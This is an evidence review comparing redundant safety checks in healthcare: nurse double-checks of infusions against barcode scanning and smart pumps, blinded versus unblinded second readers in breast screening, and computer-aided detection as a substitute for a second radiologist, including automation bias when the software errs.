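Suppose nurses set up 100 infusions wrongly. In 60 they mistyped the rate, in 20 they correctly followed a wrong order, and in 20 they swapped the lines from two bags. A second nurse who compares the pump with the order and notices four in five mistyped rates catches 48 of the 100 errors. If the electronic record programs every pump, the 60 typing errors disappear, and the same comparison catches none of the remaining 40. If the second nurse instead traced each line from the bag to the patient and noticed four in five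 swaps, she would catch 16.

Swapped lines deserve attention because the pump's settings can still look correct. For example, a pump may run plain fluid at 125 millilitres an hour on one channel and insulin at 5 on the other. If the nurse threads the two lines through the wrong channels, both settings match their orders and fall within their limits, but the patient gets insulin at 25 times the intended rate. ISMP (2025) lists a case in which a patient received an entire insulin infusion at the rate meant for fluid.

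### Which check catches which error

The table assumes that staff use each safeguard properly. "Second nurse" means one who works independently and does the task described.

| Error | Barcode scanner | Smart pump | Second nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Yes | Only if linked to the record | Yes, by checking the wristband |
| Wrong drug or strength from the shelf | Yes | No | Yes, by reading the label |
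| Order far outside the usual dose | No | Yes, for infusions | Yes, by working out a normal dose |
| Order wrong for this patient but usual for others | No | No | Sometimes, by knowing the patient |
| Wrong volume drawn into a syringe | No | No | Yes, by working out the volume first |
| Infusion rate ten times too high | No | Usually, by a hard limit | Yes, by working out the rate |
| Infusion rate slightly wrong | No | Only with autoprogramming | Yes, by working out the rate |
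| Lines swapped between channels | No | No | Yes, by tracing each line |
| Wrong drug under a correct pharmacy label | No | No | Rarely |

A "yes" in the last column is less dependable than a "yes" in the other two. In the 2018 simulation, two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. A hard limit that covers the error stops it every time if the nurse is using the drug library.

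A second nurse adds least in the first two rows. She repeats what the scanner has just done, with a greater chance of being distracted, and she has probably already heard the beep. She is most useful in the rows where both machines have a "no", and nearly all of those require her to look at the syringe, the tubing or the patient rather than a screen. If she only reads the electronic record and the pump display, she is relying on the same sources as the first nurse and will repeat any errors in them.

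### Whether the machines can replace the second nurse

None of the studies above compared scanning alone with scanning plus an independent second nurse, so any comparison must rest mostly on what each check can detect. ISMP considers scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the drug, the dose and the patient. For pump programming errors and mixed-up lines, it suggested in 2019 that a second nurse at the bedside may be the best safeguard. Autoprogramming has since weakened the case for having a colleague check the rate, at least at hospitals that use it, but not the case for having one trace the lines.

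ISMP's claim about the dose holds only when the barcode identifies the whole dose, as with a tablet or a syringe that arrives from the pharmacy with exactly the ordered amount. It fails when a nurse draws part of a vial into a syringe. Hospitals can avoid this problem by buying drugs in ready-to-use form, which also spares the nurse the arithmetic. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents said their hospitals had fully done this for injected drugs, and others blamed cost and shortages for not doing so. Some pointed out that these products are not ready to use for children, whose doses depend on their weight. Children's hospitals, which rely on double checks more than most, therefore have the least to gain from this alternative.

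Nurses may already be treating the computer as a partial substitute for a double check. In Sydney, when policy required a double check, the odds that nurses completed one were 28% lower for doses they gave with the electronic medication system than for doses on paper charts (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.53 to 0.98). The upper end of that interval is close to no difference. The difference in percentage points is also small because nurses completed nearly all the required checks. If they double-checked 95% of the doses on paper charts, 28% lower odds would mean about 93% with the electronic system. They were also less likely to ask for an optional check when they used the electronic system. They may have trusted the computer more, or a paper chart may have been easier to hand to a colleague, but the researchers did not establish which.

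There is a good case for dropping the second nurse's check where a proper scan covers the risk, as with a packaged tablet, and keeping it for a few tasks that neither machine can verify, such as drawing up insulin or connecting several infusions. This fits ISMP's advice to reserve double checks for a few dangerous drugs and steps.

Such a policy also has to deal with the doses that nurses can't scan. If nurses still bypass the scanner for one dose in ten, as they did in Koppel and colleagues' records, removing the second nurse everywhere would leave those doses with a single human check. Those doses are unlikely to be ordinary, because Koppel and colleagues found that nurses skipped scanning in emergencies, for drugs that patients had brought from home and for drugs too new to the hospital to have been given a barcode.

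A hospital could require a second nurse's check only when the scan fails. This would take far less time than checking everything twice, but it would also make a failed scan more of a nuisance. A nurse in a hurry can avoid that by scanning a spare barcode, which the computer would record as a successful scan. Respondents to ISMP's survey complained that their scanning reports do not show what happens at the bedside, and the hospitals that had made progress said that watching nurses at work helped.

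## Two radiologists, with and without sight of each other's opinion

Hiding the first answer is easier in breast screening than it was on the Sydney wards, because the reading software can hide the first radiologist's opinion from the second. Many centres use it that way, which has let researchers compare blinded and unblinded second readings on a large scale.

### What a second radiologist adds

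Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening mammograms from the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each mammogram without seeing the other's opinion, and the programme recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged.

| | First reader | Added by the second reader |
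|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 2,312 | 530 |
| Positive predictive value | 21.0% | 13.4% |

The second reader raised the cancer detection rate by 13%, from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. Most of the extra recalls needed only more imaging, but others led to 190 biopsies, 108 of which found no cancer.

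The second reading takes fairly little time. A reader spends an average of 33 to 48 seconds on a mammogram, according to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). At that speed, reading all 99,013 mammograms a second time takes 900 to 1,300 hours, or 11 to 16 hours for each extra cancer found.

Even so, the second reader missed most of the cancers that the first had missed. Both readers missed 168 cancers in these women. Of these, 162 were interval cancers, and the programme found the other six only because the radiographer who took the images had flagged them. The first reader missed these 168 and the 82 that the second caught, or 250 of 866 cancers (29%). The second reader's conditional miss rate was therefore 168 of 250, or 67%.

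That figure overstates the misses, because many interval cancers do not show on the earlier mammogram. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, cites studies in which 17% to 58% of them were visible in hindsight. If only those visible cancers count as misses, the first reader missed 16% to 23% of visible cancers, and the second missed 29% to 55% of those the first had missed. However the interval cancers are counted, even a blinded second reader was about twice as likely to miss a cancer the first had missed as to miss cancers overall, assuming that the two readers were equally good.

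Both radiologists could also see whether the radiographer would have recalled the woman, which made their blinded readings a shared check as well.

Coolen and colleagues could not tell how the first readers would have done without a second reader. A radiologist who expects a second reading may take less care, as the early-career nurses in Westbrook's simulation seem to have done. If so, a radiologist working alone would have found some of the 82 extra cancers.

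Other programmes have measured smaller or similar gains. The European Commission pooled seven studies in which readers settled disagreements by discussion or arbitration. Most of the studies dated from the days of X-ray film. Two readers found 8% more cancers than one (interval 3% to 14%), or 37 more per 100,000 mammograms. Coolen's second readers found 83 more per 100,000.

Madden Yee, in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*, reports on a study by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues of 805,206 women at 33 English centres. Second readers found 627 cancers that the first readers had missed, or 78 per 100,000 women. The first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of women, and recalling everyone whom either reader picked would have raised this to 6.19%. With arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%. They found nearly 10% more cancers than the first readers alone and recalled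 fewer women, although this count leaves out any cancers that the arbitrators wrongly dismissed.

### When the second reader can see a recall

Radiologists call one reader's influence on the next "alliterative bias". Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, looked for it in the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. For 34% of the women, the second reader was blinded to the first opinion and saw only the word "Entered" in its place. All the centres sent disagreements to arbitration.

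Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader chose recall, a blinded second reader agreed 69.8% of the time (interval 67.9% to 71.5%) and an unblinded one 74.7% of the time (73.2% to 76.1%). When the first reader cleared the woman, the second chose recall in 2.33% of cases if blinded and 2.32% if not. In about one in 20 of the first reader's recalls, unblinded second readers apparently agreed when they would otherwise have cleared the woman. Seeing that the first reader had cleared a woman made no measurable difference.

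The published counts for all the women, new and returning, also show in which cases the second readers agreed with the first. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Outcome of the first reader's recall | Second reader agreed, blinded | Second reader agreed, not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 96% | 97% |
| No cancer found | 55% | 62% |

Second readers agreed with nearly all the recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis, whether or not they could see them, so there was little room for influence. Almost all of the extra agreement concerned women in whom nobody found cancer. (Any cancer that the arbitrators dismissed counts in the second row.)

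At most centres, a woman goes straight to further tests if both readers vote to recall her. So when the second reader copies the first reader's recall, the arbitrator has no chance to cancel it. The final results fit this explanation.

| Measure | Second reader blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Readers disagreed | 3.57% | 3.37% |
| Recall rate after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |
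| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Specificity | 96.9% | 96.7% |

Blinding was associated with two fewer recalls per 1,000 women. After adjustment, the odds of recall were 13% lower for a woman of average age who had attended before (odds ratio 0.87, interval 0.83 to 0.91), and 8% lower for a 60-year-old at her first screen. Cancer detection (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.97 to 1.09) and sensitivity hardly differed.

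### A difference that blinding cannot explain

First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), even though they decide before the second reader has an opinion that could influence them. This gap of 0.26 percentage points is larger than the 0.20-point gap in the final recall rate, so in the raw figures other differences between centres could account for the whole effect. Most centres blinded either nearly all their second readings or hardly any, and those that blinded nearly all may have had more experienced readers or served different women. First readers may also choose recall more readily when they know a colleague will see their decision.

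Cooper and colleagues adjusted for age, screening history, reader and centre. In a separate analysis of six centres that used both methods, the odds of recall were 12% lower with blinding (odds ratio 0.88, interval 0.83 to 0.93). This makes it less likely that differences between centres explain the whole difference in recall. Differences between readers could still contribute, because the first reader chose whether to hide the opinion, and those who hid it may have differed from colleagues at the same centre.

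The evidence that second readers follow a recall they can see is stronger. Compared with blinded second readers, unblinded ones recalled more of the women the first reader had recalled, but no more of those the first reader had cleared. If they had been readier to recall women in general, they would have recalled more from both groups.

### Alternate months in the Netherlands

Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015), in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, used a better design for isolating the effect of blinding, because they compared months within one region rather than centres that had chosen different methods. From July 2009 to July 2011, a Dutch screening region switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month, for 87,487 mammograms in all. The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed.

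Sensitivity was 83% in the blinded months and 76% in the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.01). The recall rate was also higher in the blinded months, at 3.3% compared with 2.8%. For every 1,000 women, blinding led to 0.9 more cancers found at screening and 4.4 more recalls, or about five extra recalls for each extra cancer found. The increase in cancers found could, by itself, be due to chance (P = 0.14).

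Blinding increased both the number of cancers found and the recall rate in the Netherlands, while in England it left the number of cancers found about the same and seemed to lower the recall rate.

### How the rule for disagreements changes the effect

Much of this contrast comes from each programme's rule for handling disagreement between readers. Seeing the first opinion can influence the second reader in two ways, and the consequences depend on that rule.

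| What the second reader copies | If the programme recalls every disagreement | If it arbitrates disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| A decision to recall | Nothing changes, because the woman is coming back anyway | The woman skips arbitration, so more healthy women come back |
| A decision to clear | Fewer recalls, but the programme misses some cancers | The same, though arbitrators would have cancelled some of those recalls |

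In England, second readers copied recalls, which led to extra false alarms after arbitration. In the Dutch programme, a copied recall did not change what happened to the woman, so the lower sensitivity in the unblinded months must have another cause. Second readers probably flagged fewer women when they could see that a colleague had cleared them, either out of deference or because they made less effort. First readers may also have worked differently when they knew that the next reader could see their opinion.

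Cooper and colleagues found no sign that English readers deferred to a decision to clear, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation. Dutch readers also seem to have reacted more strongly than English readers to seeing the other reader's opinion. In the Netherlands, disagreements made up 57% of recalls in the blinded months and 29% in the unblinded months, whereas in England the disagreement rate barely changed.

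The Dutch team later tested the effect of the rule on its own data. A randomly assigned third radiologist retrospectively reviewed each disagreement and decided whether to recall the woman. Cooper and colleagues summarise the results, which appear below with those of the original comparison.

| Rule and reading method | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
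|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall every disagreement, blinded | 3.3% | 7.4 | 83% | 22% |
| Recall every disagreement, not blinded | 2.8% | 6.5 | 76% | 23% |
| Third reader decides, blinded | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76% | 31% |
| Third reader decides, not blinded | 2.3% | 6.3 | 73% | 28% |

With a third reader, blinding no longer raises the recall rate, and its advantage in sensitivity falls from seven points to about three. The lower recall rate and higher positive predictive value match the English results. By this estimate, the rule accounts for about half of the Dutch gain in sensitivity. The estimate is rough because the third reader's decisions had no consequences for any woman.

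The table also shows that blinded reading loses seven points of sensitivity when a third reader settles disagreements, because some of the women the third reader clears have cancer. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004) likewise warned in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* that a panel may miss some lesions that later prove malignant. But AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports a study by Nuala Healy and colleagues in which consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection. How much sensitivity a programme loses probably depends on how readily its arbitrators overrule a colleague who wants a recall.

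The English *Arbitration guidance* also allows arbitration when both readers chose recall, and according to Gommers, Norway holds a consensus meeting whenever at least one reader wants a recall. If one reader copies the other's recall, the case is then still reviewed, so blinding should matter less. But a panel may hesitate to overrule two colleagues who agree, not knowing that one of them followed the other.

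The Netherlands has since stopped recalling every woman whose two radiologists disagree. Gommers explains that one of the two now reassesses the images and can then recall the woman or ask a third radiologist to decide. The national recall rate in 2024 was 2.3%. A Dutch region that compared blinded and unblinded reading today would probably see a smaller gain in sensitivity than Klompenhouwer and colleagues did.

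### Why many centres leave the first opinion visible

More than half of the English centres (23 of 43) blinded fewer than 5% of second readings. This may be partly a habit from the days of film, when hiding the first opinion took more effort. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009), Dutch researchers wrote that full blinding would have been too complex in practice, so second readers tried not to look at the first opinion before deciding. They expected digital reading to solve the problem, and it largely has, since the English software hides the first opinion when the first reader selects that option.

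Another possible reason is the arbitrators' workload. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 mammograms from a Scottish service where the second reader starts out blinded but can choose to see the first reader's opinion. Pairs of readers with higher agreement sent far fewer cases to arbitration. However, blinding adds little to this work. In Cooper's data, it was associated with two more disagreements per 1,000 women, an increase of 6%.

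De Vries and colleagues also suggest that newly qualified readers could learn from seeing a colleague's opinion. However, their results suggest that seeing it can also sway a second reader's judgement. Second readers agreed more often with a first reader more experienced than themselves, and less often with a less experienced one. Two people who never see each other's answers should agree equally often whichever of them reads first, but the order made a significant difference for four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test. The service did not record which second readers had looked at the first opinion, so this pattern is indirect evidence of influence.

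The study found no link between how often a pair of readers agreed and how many cancers they found, but its 712 cancers, spread over 81 pairs, were too few to rule out a moderate effect. A new reader could get much of the same training by recording an opinion before looking at the colleague's, which would keep the check independent.

European guidance lets screening centres decide whether to blind the second reader to the first reader's opinion. Cooper and colleagues note that an earlier version recommended blinding. The current edition of the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggests double reading with consensus or arbitration, but its recommendation does not mention blinding. The Commission's 2019 evidence review called for formal blinding only in research. Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding at centres that arbitrate disagreements.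 The benefit they measured is small and may partly reflect differences between centres, but blinding costs almost nothing, and neither the English nor the Dutch data suggest that it causes more cancers to be missed.

### Extra cancers that might never have caused harm

Finding more cancers helps women only if those cancers would have harmed them. Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused symptoms, because they grow very slowly or the woman dies of something else first. This is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Gommers gives a general estimate of up to 10% of the cancers that screening finds, though published figures vary widely and nobody can tell which individual cancers are overdiagnosed.

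The cancers that only the second reader finds tend to look less dangerous. The table compares them with those the first reader found in Coolen's Dutch study and Taylor-Phillips's English one. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

| Measure | First reader's cancers | Found only by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade, among invasive cancers (Netherlands) | 39.8% | 59.0% |
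| Lowest grade, among invasive cancers (England) | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Average size of invasive cancers (England) | 16.7 mm | 14.2 mm |
| Low grade, among DCIS (England) | 8.9% | 17.0% |

Overdiagnosis is therefore probably more common among the cancers that only the second reader finds, but many of these cancers are still serious. Of the 61 invasive cancers that only the second reader found in the Dutch study, nine were of the highest grade and 11 had spread to the lymph nodes.

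Interval cancers, which appear before the next screen, give a rough indication of how many of the extra cancers found matter. If the extra cancers were all harmless, finding them would not reduce the number of interval cancers. In Klompenhouwer's blinded months, radiologists found 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 women, and 0.6 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 appeared over the next two years. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about two-thirds of the extra cancers would have come to light within two years. That fraction is very uncertain because it depends on a difference between roughly 67 and 90 interval cancers.

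In the European Commission's pooled figures, double reading was also associated with 37 more cancers found and 48 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms, though only three of the seven studies counted interval cancers. Both results are evidence against the idea that the extra cancers second readers find are mostly harmless. The Commission found no estimate of how double reading affects deaths from breast cancer, so it is unknown whether finding these extra cancers saves lives.

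## One radiologist with a computer aid against two radiologists

Double reading takes two people's time, and many screening programmes are short of readers. From the late 1990s, it seemed that computer-aided detection (CAD) software could replace the second radiologist reading a mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review of the newer systems, treats CAD as an early enthusiasm that faded. The old results can't be used to judge how accurate today's AI is, but they are a long and well-documented record of what happened when a radiologist had software marks instead of a colleague's reading.

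### Read first, then look at the marks

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a CAD system called ImageChecker for use after the radiologist's initial reading, according to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*. The software's marks were meant only to add suspicions, so a radiologist who already wanted to recall a woman was supposed to recall her even if the software had marked nothing.

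If radiologists keep to this rule, the marks can only add cancers and false alarms to those found on the first look. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 20 of 100 cancers. The software marks 12 of those 20, and the radiologist accepts half of these marks, which leaves 14 cancers missed. The marks on the other 80 cancers make no difference.

The rule doesn't ensure a careful first look. If a radiologist follows the rule but takes less care because the software's marks will come later, and misses 29 cancers instead of 20 on the first look, the same software and the same rate of acceptance leave about 20 misses. That is no better than a careful first look without the software.

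### A trial that read most mammograms both ways

CADET II, the second Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial, was the main test of CAD as a replacement for the second reader. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and her colleagues published it as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They recruited 31,057 women at three English centres and randomly assigned them to double reading, to single reading with CAD, or to both, in a ratio of 1:1:28.

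Nearly all the evidence comes from the women whose mammograms were read both ways, 28,204 of whom had usable results. Because both methods were used on the same mammograms, differences between the women can't explain a difference in the results. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) lists the 27 readers as 17 radiologists, eight specially trained radiographers and two breast clinicians.

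| Measure | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 21.1% | 18.0% |

At least one of the two methods found each of the 227 cancers. Both methods therefore found 199 + 198 − 227 = 170, which leaves 29 that only the two readers found and 28 that only the reader with CAD found. AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers* reports the same three numbers from a talk by Gilbert. Although the two methods' totals were nearly identical, for a quarter of these women, whether anyone found the cancer depended on which method the centre used.

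The percentages in the first row are too high because the count leaves out cancers that both methods missed. Gilbert and her colleagues acknowledged this but pointed out that those cancers count equally against both methods.

Single reading with CAD led to about 140 more recalls than double reading and found one fewer cancer. Arbitration may explain part of the difference in recalls. According to NEJM Clinician, a third reader or a pair of readers decided when the two readers disagreed, whereas the reader with CAD had no second reader. Gilbert told AuntMinnie that programmes using CAD should also arbitrate, to keep recalls down. The type of reader also seems to have mattered, since radiographers in the trial recalled 5.1% of women and radiologists 3.4%.

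Those extra recalls were one reason the idea failed in Britain. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, used the trial's results to estimate costs per 1,000 women. Dropping the second reader saved £1,176. In a large screening unit, the additional recalls cost £764 and equipment, maintenance and training cost £639, so CAD cost £227 more overall. In a small unit, it cost £590 more. The British programme had not adopted CAD when they wrote.

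### Which cancers each method missed

A follow-up in 2010 sorted the cancers by how they looked on the mammogram. The table shows the counts that Yee (2010) reproduces in *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities*, along with the share of each kind that the software marked correctly.

| Appearance | Found only by two readers | Found only by one reader with CAD | Found by both | Marked by the software |
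|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 13 | 16 | 116 | 87% |
| Specks of calcium | 6 | 7 | 41 | 100% |
| Distorted tissue | 7 | 1 | 6 | 50% |
| Uneven density between the breasts | 1 | 3 | 2 | 80% |
| Not recorded | 2 | 1 | 5 | – |

The researchers had expected the reader with CAD to do best on specks of calcium, because the software marks them so well. This made no difference, presumably because two human readers find most of them anyway.

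CAD did worse on cancers that appeared as distorted tissue. The two readers found 13 of these 14 cancers, and the reader with CAD found seven. Seven were found only by the two readers and one only by the reader with CAD. This split could still be chance, since it would happen about 7% of the time if the methods were equally good. But a plausible explanation is that the software looked for a dense centre, which distorted tissue usually lacks. Yee also reports that CAD was better for uneven densities, based on only four cancers.

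The software had correctly marked 68% of the 29 cancers that only the two readers recalled, but the reader with CAD had looked at the marks and dismissed them. In a later analysis of 201 cancers, described in AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?*, readers had dismissed correct marks on 16. They dismissed 5% of the marked masses but four of the seven marked distortions, and dismissed marks more often on subtle cancers than on obvious ones. Gilbert found no link between dismissals and cancer size, breast density or the number of marks.

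If the two analyses cover the same 14 distortions, the reader with CAD found three of the seven that the software marked and four of the seven that it didn't. The sample is tiny, but it contains no sign that the marks helped with the kind of cancer for which readers most needed help. As Strigini and colleagues' model implied, a better detector is of limited use if the reader judges the marked area harmless.

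### How much the software added

In CADET II, one reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers. The trial had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, so it does not show how many of those cancers the same reader would have found unaided.

Based on the 57 cancers that only one method detected, a rough 95% interval for the reader with CAD runs from 16 fewer cancers than double reading to 14 more. In the European Commission's pooled studies, a second reader increased the number of cancers found by 8%. At that rate, one unaided reader would have found about 184 cancers, 15 fewer than the pair. That is just inside the interval, so the trial can't quite exclude the possibility that the software contributed nothing, though its best estimate is that CAD made up the whole difference.

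In *Computer-aided detection in the United Kingdom National Breast Screening Programme*, Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson (2005) measured how much CAD and a second reader each raised a single reader's sensitivity. CAD raised it by 1.3% and a second reader by 8.2%, so on those figures CAD was a poor substitute for a second reader.

Guerriero and colleagues cite a review of the wider literature that supports the same conclusion. Compared with one reader alone, adding CAD significantly increased recalls but did not significantly increase the number of cancers found. Adding a second reader increased the number of cancers found, and with arbitration the recall rate fell.

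### CAD in American clinics

In the United States, where radiologists usually read mammograms alone, CAD spread more because of payment than because of evidence. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, report that radiologists used CAD for under 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. Lehman and colleagues estimate that CAD costs the country over $400 million a year.

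Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) published the first large study of CAD in ordinary clinics. They followed 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002, and seven of these introduced CAD during that time. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009.

| Measure | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
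|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities Fenton studied, recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by about a fifth. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton conceded in AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that the study covered few facilities in the early days of the technology. Yee reports in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* that Fenton's larger 2011 study again found lower specificity and no clear gain in sensitivity for invasive cancer.

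Lehman and colleagues found neither the benefit nor the extra recalls. Perhaps radiologists had by then learned to dismiss nearly every mark. Only the detection of DCIS increased, from 0.9 to 1.2 per 1,000 women. DCIS often shows up as specks of calcium, which the software marks best, and it is also the kind of cancer for which overdiagnosis is the greatest concern.

The most worrying result comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, interval 0.29 to 0.97). Taken literally, this means they missed about 17 of every 100 cancers with CAD and 10 without it.

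That result needs caution, as Lehman and colleagues say. It comes from one subgroup of a large study, and its confidence interval almost reaches 1. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. They also tended to use CAD at some sites and not at others, so the comparison is partly between sites.

AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008) reports a more favourable American result. Matthew Gromet compared single reading, single reading with CAD, and double reading at a large practice in North Carolina, and concluded that CAD improved sensitivity.

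### Why the trial and the clinics disagreed

The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. CADET II compared one reader using CAD with two readers, while the American studies compared it with one reader alone. The results conflict only if a second reader adds something that CAD would have had to match, and CADET II was too small to determine that. Khoo's study, which included the American comparison but took place in Britain, found a gain so small that Fenton or Lehman could have missed it. A small, missed gain seems the best single explanation, because it doesn't require British and American radiologists to have used the CAD marks differently.

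The two groups may well have used CAD differently, though. Readers in CADET II had four days of training, including two practising on a bank of old films, and they knew that researchers would compare their decisions with those of two colleagues. Little is known about how the American radiologists worked. Some may have looked at the marks straight away, or felt reassured when there was no mark. Lehman and colleagues excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD and the results did not change, so inexperience alone is not the explanation. But a radiologist without proper training could still repeat a bad habit for years.

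Baseline recall rates also differed. American radiologists in these studies recalled 9% or 10% of women before they used CAD, nearly three times the rate for double reading in the trial. Radiologists who recall women at that rate have probably already picked out many of the doubtful areas that CAD would mark.

False marks don't explain the gap well, since British readers also faced them, from a later version of the software that Fenton's facilities used. But they help explain why the benefit was small everywhere. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic claim, the radiologist would have to pick out one useful mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones for each extra cancer found.

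The remaining concern is confounding, because radiologists may have used CAD more for difficult mammograms and the women differed as well. In Lehman's study, 34% of the mammograms read without CAD were of Asian or Pacific Islander women, compared with 7% of those read with it. The study adjusted for ethnicity, age and the time since the last mammogram, but not for every possible confounder. CADET II avoided this problem because its radiologists read the same mammograms both ways.

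Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, had a more basic objection. He argued in AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) that most study designs were invalid, that the sound ones showed a modest rise in both sensitivity and recalls, and that CAD should be expected to find cancers earlier rather than find more of them. His last point is reasonable. Suppose the software lets a clinic find some cancers a year early. In the first year the clinic finds those as well as the usual ones, but from the second year the count returns to its old level, because some of each year's cancers were already found the year before. Equal detection rates, like the 4.1 per 1,000 in Lehman's study, are therefore weak evidence that CAD does nothing.

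Lehman's measure of sensitivity similarly leaves out some overlooked cancers. The researchers followed each woman for 12 months or until her next screen, whichever came first, so a cancer that a radiologist overlooked one year and found at the next screen did not count as a miss. Still, if CAD had been catching many overlooked cancers, it should have caught some that would otherwise have been found between screens. Such interval cancers were no rarer with CAD (0.76 per 1,000 mammograms, against 0.62 without it), and Nishikawa's objection does not explain why sensitivity would fall.

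Several researchers tried to isolate the effect of the marks by having radiologists record an opinion, switch the marks on, and record a second opinion on the same mammogram. If the radiologists follow the one-way rule, this method can show a gain in cancers found but never a loss. It also uses the first opinion as the baseline, so it can't show whether the radiologists looked less carefully at first because they knew the marks were coming. Testing for that would also require unaided readings by radiologists who knew that no marks would follow.

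## What readers do when the computer is wrong

CADET II and the American studies measured the average effect of a computer's marks, both right and wrong. An average near zero can hide a benefit on some mammograms and harm on others. Researchers have looked for harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They gave readers test sets in which the computer was often wrong.

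### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

In the British trial where 50 readers read 180 cases with and without CAD, the software made no significant difference on average. It had missed only about 15 of the cancers, too few to show how readers dealt with its misses. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore chose 60 new cases, half of them cancers, including many that the software had got wrong. Twenty readers from the trial read them with CAD and caught only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the software had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard, the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without CAD.

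| What the software had done | Cases | Right decisions with CAD | Right decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong places on a cancer case | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Left a cancer case unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Marked a healthy woman's images | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Left a healthy woman's images unmarked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The gap is widest for the unmarked cancers. Six senior readers later re-examined the cancers, knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the mammogram. Excluding those six, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

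The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second reading only after seeing the results of the first. The group without CAD recalled more women of every kind. Its odds of recalling a woman were roughly double in four of the five rows, including the row of correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped the other group. If readers in the group without CAD were generally that much readier to recall women, this would explain at least half of the gap on unmarked cancers. The missing marks may have caused the rest.

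Ten of the readers who had used CAD filled in a questionnaire. The software had missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30% in the original trial, but four of the ten thought it had missed the same proportion in both. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

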